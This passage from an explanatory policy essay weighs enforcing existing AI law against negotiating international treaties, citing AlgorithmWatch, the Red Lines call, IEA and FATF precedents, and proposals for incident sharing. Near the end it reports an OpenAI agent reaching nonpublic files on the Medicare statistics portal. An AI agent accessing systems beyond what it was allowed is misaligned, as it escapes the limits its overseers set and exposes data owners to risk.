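All this would take time, so AlgorithmWatch wants governments to enforce existing laws first. The group's head, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomes the attempt to prevent harm but thinks politicians misunderstand the problem. He thinks they are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology itself, cash.ch reports. In its response to a UN report, the group had similarly recommended dealing with present harms before "future theoretical scenarios" (AlgorithmWatch, 2024).

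Recent events give his view some support. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Their appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, called for clear limits that outsiders could verify. By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any.

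Negotiators may also weaken a treaty to get more countries to sign it. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the Council of Europe's convention to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity. The companies that Spielkamp wants to control are in the private sector.

The main reply is that governments can move quickly in a crisis. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, cites the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Governments founded the energy agency in November 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. FATF started in 1989 without a treaty and published its first recommendations the next year. Both began with a small group of governments working on a specific task, and others joined later.

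These examples are encouraging but somewhat selective. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the treaty that required most states to accept full inspections took effect only in 1970. According to the article, the 15% global minimum tax that governments negotiated through the OECD in 2021 unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States. An AI agreement reached quickly could also unravel if it depended on one government's support.

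Enforcement has limits too, even apart from the disputed exemption for testing. The EU cannot order a company to withdraw a model it sells only outside the EU, but a copy of that model could still attack a European hospital. Better EU enforcement would reduce this danger only if it led the company to change its behaviour everywhere.

The two approaches conflict mainly over staff. A specialist who spends a month drafting international thresholds cannot spend that month testing models, and the AI Office has few specialists to spare. However, diplomats can do much of the early negotiation, so the conflict would become serious only once the technical work began. AlgorithmWatch has not always wanted treaties to wait. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, written while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, urged the EU not to delay the convention and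 called for the convention and the Act to complement each other.

After the October meeting, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed that interested countries start with a pilot programme for sharing incident reports securely, which would take little time from enforcement. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that he compared the idea with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. A suitable subject for the pilot would be the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent reached nonpublic files on the scheme's statistics portal. An Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update, but other governments could still learn how it got in.

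The AI Office could join such a pilot now if it shared only general lessons and left out the company secrets that Article 78 protects.

At a meeting in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wants the framework backed by independent and credible oversight. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. If the AI Office completes its first formal evaluation of a model by then, governments at the Dialogue will have a real case for testing whether they would accept one another's work.
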